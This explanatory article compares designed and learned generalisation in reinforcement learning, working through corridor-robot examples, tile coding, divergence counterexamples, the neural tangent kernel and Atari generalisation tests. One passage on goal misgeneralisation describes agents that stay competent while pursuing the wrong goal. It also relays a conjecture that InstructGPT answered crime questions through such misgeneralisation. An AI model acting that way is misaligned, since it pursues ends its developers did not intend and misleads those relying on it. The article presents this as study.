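# Inspecting and debugging learned and hand-specified generalisation in AI systems

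## Generalisation, and what it means to inspect and debug it

Generalisation, in artificial intelligence, is the effect that training a system on some situations has on its behaviour in others. No training covers every situation that a system will meet in use, so much of its later behaviour depends on generalisation. In designed (or hand-specified) generalisation, people fix the rule for how the system generalises before training begins, for example by writing down which properties of a situation it should respond to. In learned generalisation, the rule forms during training in the weights of a neural network, which is a program built from many simple connected units; the weights are the adjustable strengths of the connections. An engineer who wants to know why a system misbehaved can start from a written specification if the rule was designed, but has to start from a large array of numbers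 if it was learned.

Much of the comparison between learned and hand-specified generalisation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

### A robot in a corridor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger just beyond square 5. The robot is the agent, the thing that learns and acts. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are a step left and a step right. After each action it receives a numerical reward, which is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for any other step. Reaching the charger ends the run. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

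Reward arrives only at the end, so the robot needs some way to measure whether it is getting closer. A value function provides this by estimating, for each state, the total future reward expected from there. Designers usually make later reward count slightly less by multiplying it by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, squares near the charger should have higher values than squares far from it.

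Suppose the robot keeps its value function as a table, V, with a zero for every square. After each step from a state S to a next state S′, with reward R, it computes the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value it had predicted for S and what the step has now given it reason to expect:

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, V(S) ← V(S) + αδ, where the step size α is, for example, 0.5. On the first run, every error is zero until the robot steps from square 5 onto the charger. That step gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(5) rises to 0.5. If the robot walks straight down the corridor on the second run, the step from square 4 to square 5 earns no reward, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(4) rises to 0.225. Over many runs, positive values spread backwards along the corridor, and a policy of stepping towards the higher value takes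 the robot to the charger.

Richard Sutton, the inventor of temporal-difference learning, used chess to explain the same mechanism in a September 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Taking an opponent's piece does not win the game, but it raises the predicted chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the moves that led to the capture.

### Influence from one state to another

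The robot's table does not generalise. Each update changes only one entry, so training on square 5 does not affect the stored value of square 4 until the robot next walks through square 4. This is tolerable with five squares, but backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, most of which a program will never see. Designers therefore replace the table with a function that has far fewer weights than there are states, so changing one weight changes the values of many states.

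If the corridor robot stores a single number for squares 4 and 5, its first arrival at the charger raises the value of both, although that step gave it no direct evidence about square 4. The shared number is the weight on a feature, which is a property of the input that the system responds to. Here, the feature is "the robot is in the last two squares". A system's representation is the set of features it uses to encode a situation.

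Sutton calls this spread from one state to others generalisation. He described it to Patel as "some kind of influence of training on one state on other states", and added that it always happens and can be good or bad. In the corridor, sharing a number between squares 4 and 5 saves time if both are safe. If square 4 has a hole in the floor, the same sharing raises the value of walking into the hole. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, to mean good performance on data a system has not seen. Sutton's definition also covers harmful cases, such as his example of a network that loses old skills when someone trains it on a new task.

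Sutton was not entirely consistent in how he used his definition. When Patel offered language models' progress from simple sums to Olympiad mathematics as an example of generalisation, Sutton replied that if only one solution fits all the problems, finding it does not count, because generalisation requires that the system could have gone one way or another. That condition fits awkwardly with his definition, since training on some problems changed the answers to others whether or not another solution existed. The definition by influence is more useful for debugging because one can in principle measure influence by training on one state and checking what changed elsewhere. Sutton also claimed that researchers, not gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce error), produce good generalisation. That claim is about what causes good influence and does not change the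 meaning of the word "generalisation".

### Some names for bad generalisation

An input is out-of-distribution when the process that produced or selected it differs from the one behind the training data. Developers commonly test a system on examples they set aside at random from the same collection as the training data, which shows how the system handles similar inputs but not how it handles out-of-distribution ones.

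A shortcut is a cue that works in training but is not what the designer meant the system to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that pass tests on data like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. They give the example of pictures in which stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which are smaller, are always in the other two corners. A network could separate the two by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, and no number of similar pictures would reveal which rule it had learned. An agent that plays the video game Pong can likewise do well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends partly on what people wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the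 beholder".

Goal misgeneralisation is the form of this problem that most concerns people who build agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as when an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. If someone moves the charger to the left end of the corridor and the robot still moves competently to the right, its goal has misgeneralised. If the robot spins on the spot, it has lost its competence, which researchers call capability misgeneralisation.

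The difference affects what an engineer should do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a transition model, which predicts the result of each action. A better transition model will probably reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the component that scores outcomes is systematically biased, improving the transition model can make the behaviour worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong end.

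### Designed and learned are matters of degree

No working system is wholly designed or wholly learned. People can specify generalisation at several levels, and most systems mix them.

People can write the features a system uses. Arthur Samuel did this in the 1950s for a checkers program. It scored a board by adding up weighted features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. Training adjusted most of the weights, but Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage himself. Anyone with his list of features could tell which boards the program was able to treat as alike, whatever its final weights.

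Designers can fix the architecture, the pattern of connections in a network, and leave the features to training. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned 49 Atari video games this way. Its designers used the same architecture for every game and reset the weights before each one. The early layers were convolutional, so they applied the same small detectors at every position in the image. A training step on a shape in one corner therefore also changed how those layers responded to the same shape elsewhere. This is designed generalisation, although nobody had named a feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the shortcut of telling the stars and moons apart by position. Later layers can reintroduce position, however, and DQN had one that could do so because it connected to every position separately.

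Designers can fix the form of the policy. They might require a Pong player's policy to be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and limit the questions to named quantities such as the height of the ball. Training then chooses the questions and their order. The result is a programmatic policy, meaning one in the form of a program or tree, and a person can at least read each step.

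Developers can also supply little beyond the reward and the training data. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI further trained on people's ratings of its answers, is close to this extreme. Its developers chose an architecture, but the architecture contains almost nothing about what makes an answer good. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* relays a conjecture, which it labels speculative, about why InstructGPT competently answered questions its developers never meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The conjecture is that this came from goal misgeneralisation and not from a badly chosen reward.

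The boundaries between these levels are blurry. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned its own internal features by playing against itself. The first version received a nearly raw description of the board, but Tesauro had chosen the 198 numbers in that description, and one of them switched on when a point held a single piece, which the opponent can hit. He later added specialised backgammon features and kept the learning method, so it would be hard to say when the program stopped being a learned system and became a designed one.

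All of these choices add assumptions that the data do not contain. Geirhos and colleagues use the standard term inductive bias for the total of such assumptions, and they argue that data alone rarely determine what a system will do on new inputs. A learned system has an inductive bias as much as a designed one does, but the learned system's designers may not be able to say what its bias is.

### Reading, checking and repair

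Inspecting and debugging a system involves at least three jobs. Reading is stating in human terms what the system represents and how it uses those representations. Checking is testing whether that statement is true of the system and predicts its behaviour in new situations. Repair is changing the system so that a known failure stops and the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Checking and repair can still be hard after the reading is done, even in ordinary software.

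The example comes from Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*. Binary search is a method of finding an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. The middle comes from one line of code:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Jon Bentley, who published a version of the routine in his book *Programming Pearls*, explained that the corresponding line averages the two numbers and rounds down. Almost any programmer would read it that way, and Bentley both proved his program correct and tested it. But that reading is wrong when the sum of the two numbers exceeds 2³¹ − 1, the largest value the computer can store in the fixed number of bits it uses for each number. The sum then wraps round to a negative number, and half of a negative number is not a position in any list. The fault can appear once a list has about a billion entries, a size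 nobody expected in the 1980s. It went unnoticed for about two decades in Bentley's program and for about nine years in the version Bloch wrote for Java.

The code was easy to read, but a proof and a set of tests both missed its error. The proof presumably treated the variables as ordinary whole numbers, which never overflow, and the tests did not use lists long enough to cause an overflow. Bloch points out that certainty would require testing every possible input, which is seldom feasible.

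Bloch's correct diagnosis did not ensure a correct repair. By 2006 he had identified the fault, confirmed by a program that had crashed, and he published corrections. In 2008 he added that Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, had found that the correction for C and C++ was not guaranteed to work, because it still added the two numbers in a form for which the language standard does not define the result of an overflow.

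The robot example has the same gaps. An observer who watches the robot in training may report that it heads for the charger. This explanation is plausible because it fits everything the robot has done, but if the robot in fact just goes right, the explanation is not faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what the system actually computes. Moving the charger would show which the robot does. That discovery would not by itself retrain the robot, and retraining it with the charger in different places might spoil something else it does. The jobs also don't have to be done in order. An engineer can retrain a system until a failure disappears without ever learning what caused it, but will then have little idea whether the failure is gone or now occurs in other situations.

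*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) uses "interpretability" for a quality of the model itself and "explainability" for producing an account of a trained model afterwards, from outside. It calls a model simulatable if a person could work through its operation, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense. No type of system has either property automatically. A person may be unable to follow a very deep decision tree but may easily follow a neural network with a handful of units. A simple rule over obscure inputs is not decomposable, however short it is, so writing features by hand does not guarantee that they are readable.

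Glanois and colleagues also consider such systems useful because engineers can debug and correct them more easily. The binary search routine supports this only in part. It is short enough to work through by hand, every line has a plain meaning, and once someone had located the fault, correcting it meant changing a single line. But the fault in Bloch's version was found because it broke a user's program, even though anyone could have read the code for years beforehand.

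## What can be calculated in advance about designed generalisation

The corridor robot that keeps one number for squares 4 and 5 uses state aggregation, the simplest kind of designed generalisation. Before training, the designer sorts all the states into groups that each share one number. An update to one state changes only its own group's number, so the list of groups shows every state that one update can affect.

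However, generalisation stops abruptly at the edge of each group. Suppose a robot's position is a number between 0 and 1, and the designer divides this range into five groups of width 0.2. Positions 0.41 and 0.59 then always have the same value, but what the robot learns at 0.59 doesn't affect the value at 0.61, even though the two positions are much closer together. Smaller groups would be more precise, but the robot would have to learn about each one separately.

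Tile coding eases this trade-off by using several sets of groups. The designer divides the range into tiles, which together form a tiling, and then lays more tilings over the same range, each shifted slightly. Any position lies in exactly one tile of each tiling. Every tile has its own weight, and the value of a position is the sum of the weights of the tiles that contain it. State aggregation is tile coding with a single tiling.

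### The reach of a single update

Let f(s) be the list of feature values for a state s. In tile coding, the list has a 1 for each tile that contains s and a 0 for every other tile. If w is the list of weights, the value function is

V(s) = w·f(s)

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the results. Researchers call such a function linear. With step size α and temporal-difference error δ, an update at s changes the weights to w + αδf(s). The value of some other state s′ then becomes

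(w + αδf(s))·f(s′) = w·f(s′) + αδ f(s)·f(s′)

so the update at s has changed the value of s′ by αδ f(s)·f(s′). In tile coding, the product f(s)·f(s′) is just the number of tiles that the two states share.

For example, take four tilings with tiles 0.2 wide, each shifted by 0.05 from the one before. Position 0.52 lies in the tiles that run from 0.35 to 0.55, 0.40 to 0.60, 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.50 to 0.70. If αδ = 0.25, an update at 0.52 has these effects:

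| Position | Tiles shared with 0.52 | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 0.58 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.63 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the designer knows the features but not the errors the robot will meet. The proportions in the table don't depend on those errors. Position 0.58 receives three quarters of any correction made at 0.52. A designer can therefore make a table of influence before the robot has moved, by picking a few hundred representative states and calculating f(s)·f(s′) for every pair.

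After training, an engineer who has a log of the states and errors can also use the formula to find the steps that raised a value that should be low, because the final value of s′ equals its starting value plus the sum of αδ f(s)·f(s′) over every update. Many practical methods update the weights along an eligibility trace, z, instead of f(s). The trace is a fading record of the features from recent steps, so the change at s′ becomes αδ z·f(s′), which also depends on the path the robot took.

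Two designs can represent exactly the same value functions and still spread updates differently. Sherstov and Stone (2005) proved this for tilings along a single dimension in *Function Approximation via Tile Coding*. Six tilings of wide tiles can express the same functions as one tiling of narrow tiles if both distinguish positions equally finely, but the six tilings spread each update further. Sherstov and Stone compared one, three and six tilings at the same resolution in a grid world with a cliff. When the penalty for a fall was 100 points, the designs with more tilings learned faster at first, because one fall also lowered the value of similar actions that the agent had not yet tried. The single tiling did best in the end, although by then the differences were only a few percentage points. A designer can calculate in advance how far each update will spread, but no single breadth was best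 throughout training.

### Finding and fixing a leak across a wall

Suppose a thin wall stands at 0.60, with a charger on its left and no way through. The robot finds the charger from 0.52, which produces a positive error there. According to the table, this update also raises the value at 0.63 by 0.50 and at 0.68 by 0.25, and leaves 0.73 unchanged. A robot on the right that steps towards higher values will therefore walk up to the wall and stay there. The designer could predict this failure without running the robot if someone thought to look up positions on opposite sides of the wall.

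The cause is also easy to locate. One tiling has an edge at 0.60, but the other three each have a tile that crosses it, running from 0.45 to 0.65, from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.55 to 0.75. The designer can cut each of these tiles at the wall and give the two parts separate weights. An update at 0.52 will still change the value at 0.58 by 0.75, but it will no longer affect the values at 0.63 or 0.68.

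This comes close to an ideal repair. Any two positions on the same side share as many tiles as before, so the spread within each side stays the same. If both halves of each cut tile start with the old tile's weight, the cut doesn't change any values, and further training on the right can lower the false values there without changing those on the left. The drawback is that the repair adds three weights, each of which gets less training than the tile it came from. Making the tiles narrower would work less well. With tiles half as wide and half as far apart, positions 0.58 and 0.61 would still share three tiles, and updates would reach only half as far everywhere else.

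Sherstov and Stone's grid world also had a wall, and they prevented leaks more drastically, by giving every combination of cell and direction of travel its own tiles. These tiles spanned only one other parameter of the action. No update could spread directly from one cell to another, but the agent therefore had to learn about each cell separately.

### Boyan and Moore's failures and Sutton's reply

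The table describes one update, but training consists of very many. Each uses estimates from earlier updates, so a small error can compound. In the mid-1990s, Boyan and Moore showed in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting errors can be severe in simple tasks.

The program was given a full model of each task, so it could work out the result of any action without trying it. For each state in a fixed sample, it estimated the cost of reaching the goal by adding the cost of the best next step to the estimated cost of the remaining steps. Lower values were therefore better. It then fitted a function to these values and repeated the calculation with the new function.

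The easiest task was an empty square with the goal in the top right corner. The true cost of reaching the goal from a point (x, y) was 20 − 10x − 10y, which linear and quadratic regression can both represent perfectly. Linear regression took more than 500 rounds to reach an optimal policy, and Boyan and Moore called its success lucky because it had fitted the intermediate steps badly. Quadratic regression diverged, meaning that its estimates never settled. The early estimates were flat in the middle and dropped near the goal, and the quadratic fitted to them set the cost in the opposite corner too low. In the next round, moving towards that corner therefore appeared to reduce the cost, which lowered the estimate further. The resulting policy led away from the goal.

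The influence formula helps to explain why quadratic features are risky. A full quadratic uses the features 1, x, y, x², xy and y². For any two points in the square, the product f(s)·f(s′) is at least 1, so with incremental updates a correction at any point would change the value everywhere. A correction at the goal corner would change the value at the opposite corner by a sixth as much as at the goal. Boyan and Moore refitted the whole function each round instead of updating it incrementally, so the one-sixth figure does not apply exactly, but their features had the same global reach.

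But limiting the reach did not reliably prevent the problem. Boyan and Moore also tried locally weighted regression, which estimates each value mainly from nearby samples. It worked in the empty square and on a task in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. When they added two puddles to the square, with a penalty for entering them, the method diverged every time, even though it could fit the true values almost perfectly. A neural network diverged on both the puddle task and the car task.

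Their solution, an algorithm called Grow-Support, starts at the goal and works outwards. Before accepting a state's estimated cost, it simulates the journey from a neighbouring state to check that the robot can reach the goal at that cost. It reached near-optimal policies in every combination of task and function they had tested. If it stops before accepting every sampled state, the remaining states help with debugging by showing where the function performs poorly.

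Sutton reported good results with tile coding on all three of the control tasks that Boyan and Moore had described. His 1996 paper, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, has the same main title as theirs. His agents had no model and learned online, updating their estimates for the states they met while acting. He used 5 tilings of 5 by 5 tiles for the puddles and 10 tilings of 9 by 9 tiles for the car. He also added a harder task, the acrobot, in which a two-part robot hangs from a bar and has to swing its feet above the bar. The agent learned this task as well, using 48 tilings with 18,648 tiles in total to cover the four state variables.

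Sutton also disagreed with Boyan and Moore's remedy, which was to replace estimates based on other estimates with the costs of complete journeys. He varied how far his own method relied on complete outcomes, and in each of four tasks it did worst when it relied on them entirely.

Sutton's results show that function approximation and temporal-difference learning can work together on these tasks. They don't show that tile coding was responsible for the success, because he changed both the features and the way the agent chose states to learn from. Boyan and Moore's failure with locally weighted regression suggests that local features alone would not have been enough.

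### A bound on the final error

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, attributed such conflicting results mainly to the choice of training states, as Sutton had suggested to them. They proved that temporal-difference learning with a linear value function converges if the features and the policy stay fixed, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the states come from actual runs of that policy. If a designer draws the states in other proportions, the weights can grow without limit.

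They also proved a bound on the final error. Call the smallest error that any weights could achieve with the given features e, and the error that training ends with E. Both are averages of the squared error, followed by a square root, in which each state counts according to how often the policy visits it. Looking one step ahead multiplies an error by at most the discount factor γ, and refitting the result to the features cannot increase it. At the point where training settles, the learned values therefore lie within γE of the best possible fit. The best fit itself lies e from the truth, so

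E ≤ e + γE, and therefore E ≤ e/(1 − γ)

With a discount of γ = 0.9, the final error E is at most 10 times the best achievable error e, and with γ = 0.99 it is at most 100 times e. A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter bound. The two parts of the error are at right angles in the geometry of the proof, so E² ≤ e² + γ²E². This reduces the factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), which is about 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99.

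This is an unusually strong guarantee for a learning system, but a designer can infer less about behaviour from it than it may seem. The designer can calculate the factor in advance but usually not e, because that requires the true values. If the features do not distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one, e may be large and the bound will permit a large error. The average can also hide a serious mistake in a rare state. An error of 100 in a state that the robot visits once in 10,000 steps adds as much to the squared error as an error of 1 everywhere.

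The theorem also covers only predicting values for a fixed policy. The agents in Sutton's experiments changed their policies as their estimates changed, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that their analysis does not apply to such cases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon later gave a weaker guarantee for the simplest form of Sutton's algorithm, showing that its weights stay within a bounded region but may keep oscillating. The values therefore cannot grow for ever, but the agent could still switch between good and bad policies.

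### Divergence with features anyone can read

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) contains the best-known example of what happens when the training states come in the wrong proportions. In the version now usually used, six outer states lead to a seventh, central state, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so every state's true value is zero. The estimated value of outer state i is 2wᵢ + w₈, and that of the central state is w₇ + 2w₈. Anyone can read these features, and setting all eight weights to zero would give the correct values.

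If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, each outer state has a value of 3 and the central state has a value of 12. Suppose we train once on each of the seven states and apply all the changes together. Each outer state has a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so its error is 8.88. An outer state shares only w₈ with the central state, and the product of their features for that weight is 2. The six outer updates therefore raise the central value by 6 × 0.01 × 8.88 × 2, or about 1.07. The central state's own error is only −0.12, which lowers its value by 0.006.

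After one round, the central value is about 13.06 and the outer values are about 3.89. The outer error has grown from 8.88 to 9.04 because the updates raised the target by more than they raised the outer values. The error keeps growing in further rounds, and the values grow without limit.

A robot moving through these states would spend almost all its time in the central one, where each update pulls the value down. Training equally on all seven states removes that correction. A designer who looked only at the influence between pairs of states would not be alarmed by a product of 2, because the fault depends on both how far each update spreads and how often it happens.

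Designers can sometimes detect this kind of fault before training. Schoknecht and Merke derived conditions under which a given learning algorithm with a given set of linear features will converge when trained on a fixed collection of transitions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a design that fails them may still converge. Designers can also fix the fault without changing the features. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, recounts how gradient temporal-difference methods removed the divergence by changing the learning rule. Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar proposed another rule, which penalises the updates to make them converge.

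### Too many tiles, and the wrong tiles

The number of tiles in tile coding also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a designer divides each variable into 6 intervals, one tiling needs 36 tiles for two variables, 1,296 for four and about 60 million for ten. Sutton reduced the number of tiles for the acrobot by basing most of the tilings on only some of its four variables. Of the 48 tilings, only 12 used all four variables, and another 12 used just one each.

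Ignoring variables makes updates spread further. Two acrobot positions that agree on one variable and are far apart on the other three share the 3 tiles that depend only on the matching variable, so an update at one changes the value of the other by a sixteenth as much. The designer has to judge whether that is sensible or harmful. For inputs as large as Atari screens, designers have written more specialised features, such as the Blob-PROST set, which records the relative positions of coloured patches.

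Sutton also recommended hashing, which uses a fixed, random-looking rule to assign a large number of tiles to a much smaller number of weights. Large parts of the state space rarely matter, and he reported that hashing often saves a great deal of memory with little loss of performance. But two tiles from unrelated places can collide, meaning that they get the same weight. If the corridor were longer and the tile from 0.40 to 0.60 shared a weight with the one from 2.40 to 2.60, an update at 0.52 would change the value at 2.52 by 0.25. An engineer who knows the hashing rule can still calculate this effect, but a drawing of the tiles would not show it, and describing the design as "nearby positions affect one another" would leave it out.

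The designer may also be wrong about which states are alike. The influence table can show that a system treats two positions alike, but not whether it should. *Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* reports a test of 18 reasonable-looking designs on the car and puddle tasks, with 1, 5 or 10 tilings and between 5 and 250 tiles along each variable. Only six learned a good policy for the car in the time allowed, and only seven did for the puddles. The designs that learned fastest were not the ones that eventually performed best, and they differed between the two tasks. All 18 were equally easy to read, so readability did not help in choosing between them.

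### Letting training choose the tiles

The same paper proposes a method, adaptive tile coding, that leaves part of the choice to the learning system. It starts with a single tiling of four large tiles and splits them as training goes on. For each tile, the program records the smallest error so far. When 50 updates in a row fail to lower the smallest error recorded for the tile they changed, the program treats learning as stalled and splits one tile in half.

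The algorithm decides which tile to split by keeping a running estimate of the weight that each possible half would have. One version splits the tile whose halves differ most in value. Another splits the tile where a division would most often change the agent's choice of action. Across 25 trials on each task, the second version produced better policies, which were close to optimal in both tasks.

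The final tiles in the puddle task show why. The value-based version put its smallest tiles in and around the puddles, where the penalty changes steeply. But the best action is much the same throughout a puddle, so the extra detail there did little to improve the policy. The action-based version put its small tiles on the right of the square, where the best action varies between up and right. Someone who judged the tiles only by how accurately they represented value would have refined the wrong places.

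Part of the benefit came from starting with large tiles, which spread early updates widely, and then splitting them, which confined later updates to smaller areas. When the experimenters took the best final tiles, reset the weights to zero and trained again without further splits, the agents learned much more slowly. Sherstov and Stone reached a similar conclusion with a program that narrowed the spread of updates as its estimates became more reliable. From about episode 450 to episode 49,000, it outperformed their fixed-breadth designs, but the narrowest of these then overtook it.

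Adaptive tile coding needs a model that gives the result of every action, and it was tested with only two state variables. A designer can also calculate less in advance, because the positions of the tiles aren't known before training. At any point during training, the designer can draw the current tiles and apply the influence formula to them, but the results hold only until the next split.

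## Why a learned rule of generalisation is not written down

Before a tile-coded robot has moved, its designer can count the tiles that two positions share and calculate how an update at one position will affect the other. A neural network has no tiles to count. An engineer can still calculate how an update on one input will affect the network's outputs for other inputs, but the result depends on the current weights, which change throughout training.

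The calculation uses the gradient, ∇V(s), which is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the value of state s changes as that weight increases. A temporal-difference update at s moves the weights by αδ∇V(s), so the value of another state s′ changes, to first order, by

αδ ∇V(s)·∇V(s′)

"To first order" means that the formula treats the value as a straight-line function of the weights, which is accurate only for small updates. If the value function is linear, the gradient is the feature list f(s), and the formula becomes the one for tile coding. For a network, researchers call the dot product of the two gradients the neural tangent kernel. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes it as a weight-dependent measure of similarity between two inputs. Two states are similar in this sense if changing the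 same weights moves both their values in the same direction.

### A network with one unit

A network with a single unit is enough to show the difference from tile coding. Let the value of position x be

V(x) = u · max(0, qx)

The rectified linear unit multiplies its input x by the weight q and replaces any negative result with zero. The weight u then scales the output. When x and q are positive, the gradient has two entries, qx for u and ux for q. The kernel for two positive positions x and x′ is therefore (q² + u²)xx′.

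Suppose both weights are 1 and αδ = 0.25, as in the tile-coding example. The kernel is then 2xx′. An update at x = 0.52 changes the value there by 0.25 × 2 × 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.14, and the value at x = 1 by 0.25 × 2 × 0.52 × 1, or 0.26. If q were 2, the factor 2 in the kernel would become 2² + 1² = 5, and each change would be two and a half times as large.

| Position | Change with four tilings | Change with u = 1, q = 1 | Change with u = 1, q = 2 |
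|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

With tile coding, no position can share more tiles with 0.52 than 0.52 itself does, so an update at 0.52 never has a larger effect elsewhere. The network's update, however, has its largest effect at the far end of the range.

The network's figures are also out of date after one step. The update at 0.52 raises both weights to 1.13, which raises the kernel's factor from 2 to about 2.55. The first-order formula is slightly wrong even for the first step, since the value at x = 1 actually rises by 0.277.

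A learned rule is also harder to repair. The designer could stop the tile-coded values from leaking across a thin wall at 0.60 by cutting three tiles. The one-unit network has no tiles to cut, and any change to u or q that lowers the value at 0.63 also lowers it at 0.52. A network with more units could represent the wall, but training would have to put a boundary there.

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives the gradient formula for the family of methods that includes DQN. These methods estimate a value, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. To first order, the change in the Q-values is the product of the kernel, the frequency of each state and action in the training data, and the gap between the current estimates and their targets. The kernel stays constant with linear features but changes between updates in a network.

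Achiam and colleagues also found a condition under which updates with a fixed kernel are certain to bring the Q-values closer to the correct ones. If the discount is 0.99 and all state-action pairs are equally common, the condition requires the kernel entries linking a pair to all the others to add up to at most 1/199 of the pair's entry with itself. They call this condition extremely restrictive, and a network that met it would hardly generalise.

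The kernel is still useful in practice. One algorithm calculates it for each small batch of training examples and uses its inverse to cancel the spread of updates between examples in the batch. The algorithm needed a lot of computation, but on simulated robots it performed near or above the best methods of the time, without the usual tricks for keeping training stable.

Theorists often study networks so wide that the kernel barely changes during training and would therefore need to be calculated only once. However, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) warns that the usual assumptions behind the kernel do not fit common reinforcement learning.

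### Catastrophic interference

Suppose the one-unit network already has the right value at x = 1, and the robot then spends a long time near 0.52. Every correction at 0.52 moves the value at 1 by almost twice as much, so the robot loses a correct estimate without going near that position. An engineer who searched the training log for a bad update at 1 would not find one. Researchers use the term catastrophic interference for cases like this, where training on new data overwrites what a network learned from old data.

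If the training examples come in random order, old ones keep returning and can undo the interference from new ones. A reinforcement learning agent meets states in sequence, and which states it meets changes with its policy, so new learning can interfere with old learning even on a single task. DQN reduces this problem with experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. It also uses a target network, a copy of the network that supplies the training targets and is updated only occasionally.

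Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Geometric Input Transformation Methods for Fast Online Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the interference to the shape of the region in which a rectified linear unit responds. With raw inputs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. To reduce the interference, they tile-coded the inputs before passing them to the network. Tile coding represents each position as zeros and ones, which mark a corner of a many-dimensional cube. A flat boundary can separate one corner from all the others, so a unit can respond to just a small area of the original space. It doesn't have to, however, and they noted that units rarely divide the space neatly among themselves.

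Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this on the underpowered car and the acrobot. They trained networks on raw inputs, inputs sorted into bins, and tile-coded inputs, using five methods that ranged from plain gradient descent to a combination of experience replay, a target network and adaptive step sizes. For the car, 8 tilings of 4 by 4 tiles turned position and velocity into 128 zeros and ones. Over 30 runs of each setting, the networks with tile-coded inputs outperformed those with raw inputs, and binning helped in most cases. Tile coding and binning also made the networks less sensitive to the choice of step size.

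To test whether reduced interference could explain the improvement, Ghiassian and colleagues sampled 500 states and calculated the kernel for every pair, divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The average was lower with binned or tile-coded inputs. They could apply this measure only when the network was predicting values for a fixed policy, so they treated the link with better control as suggestive. A low average is not good in itself, because a table, which does not generalise, would score zero for every pair of different states.

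These networks are partly designed, because people choose the tiles and training determines how they are combined. The tiles make it easier for influence to stay local, but an engineer still has to calculate the kernel from the trained weights to check whether it did.

### A Q-network on slightly altered boards

Interference damages estimates for states the agent has trained on. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied states that an agent could never have met in training but should be able to handle. They built an adjustable copy of the Atari game Amidar, in which the player scores by travelling along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They trained Q-networks on the standard board, then changed one thing on it before play began. In one example, they filled in a single segment, which leaves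 the player slightly closer to finishing the level, and the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

In the full experiments, the most damaging changes were filling in one to four segments and moving the player's starting position. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without travelling along a single segment. It also overestimated how well it would do.

The boards with filled segments or random starting positions were not much harder in themselves. New agents that Witty and colleagues trained on them earned 77% and 90%, respectively, of the original agent's normal reward. With enemies removed, even an agent trained for that condition earned only 14%, so a low score there is weak evidence about generalisation.

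Longer training raised the reward on the standard board but made generalisation slightly worse. Starting each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled the reward on the altered boards, so the narrow range of training situations was part of the problem. This evidence comes from one game and the methods of 2018, but it shows that an agent's normal score reveals little about its rule. Witty and colleagues had to rebuild the game to learn that filled segments mattered, whereas a designer with a short list of hand-written features could have looked up which ones a filled segment changes.

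### Writing down what a network assumes

When nobody has written down a network's features, people can try to write features that do the same job. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) did this for DQN in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*. They identified three assumptions in DQN's architecture and added them one at a time to a linear value function.

The initial, simple feature set divides the screen into a 16 by 14 grid of tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each tile. This gives 28,672 features, each meaning something like "there is a red pixel in this region".

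DQN's convolutional layers apply the same detectors everywhere on the screen, which suits games in which the distance between two objects matters more than their positions. Liang and colleagues therefore added features for pairs of colours at a given offset anywhere on the screen, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. The new set beat all four earlier feature sets they compared it with in 41 of 53 games. In Pong, it won by 20 points to 15 on average, whereas earlier sets had rarely scored more than a few points.

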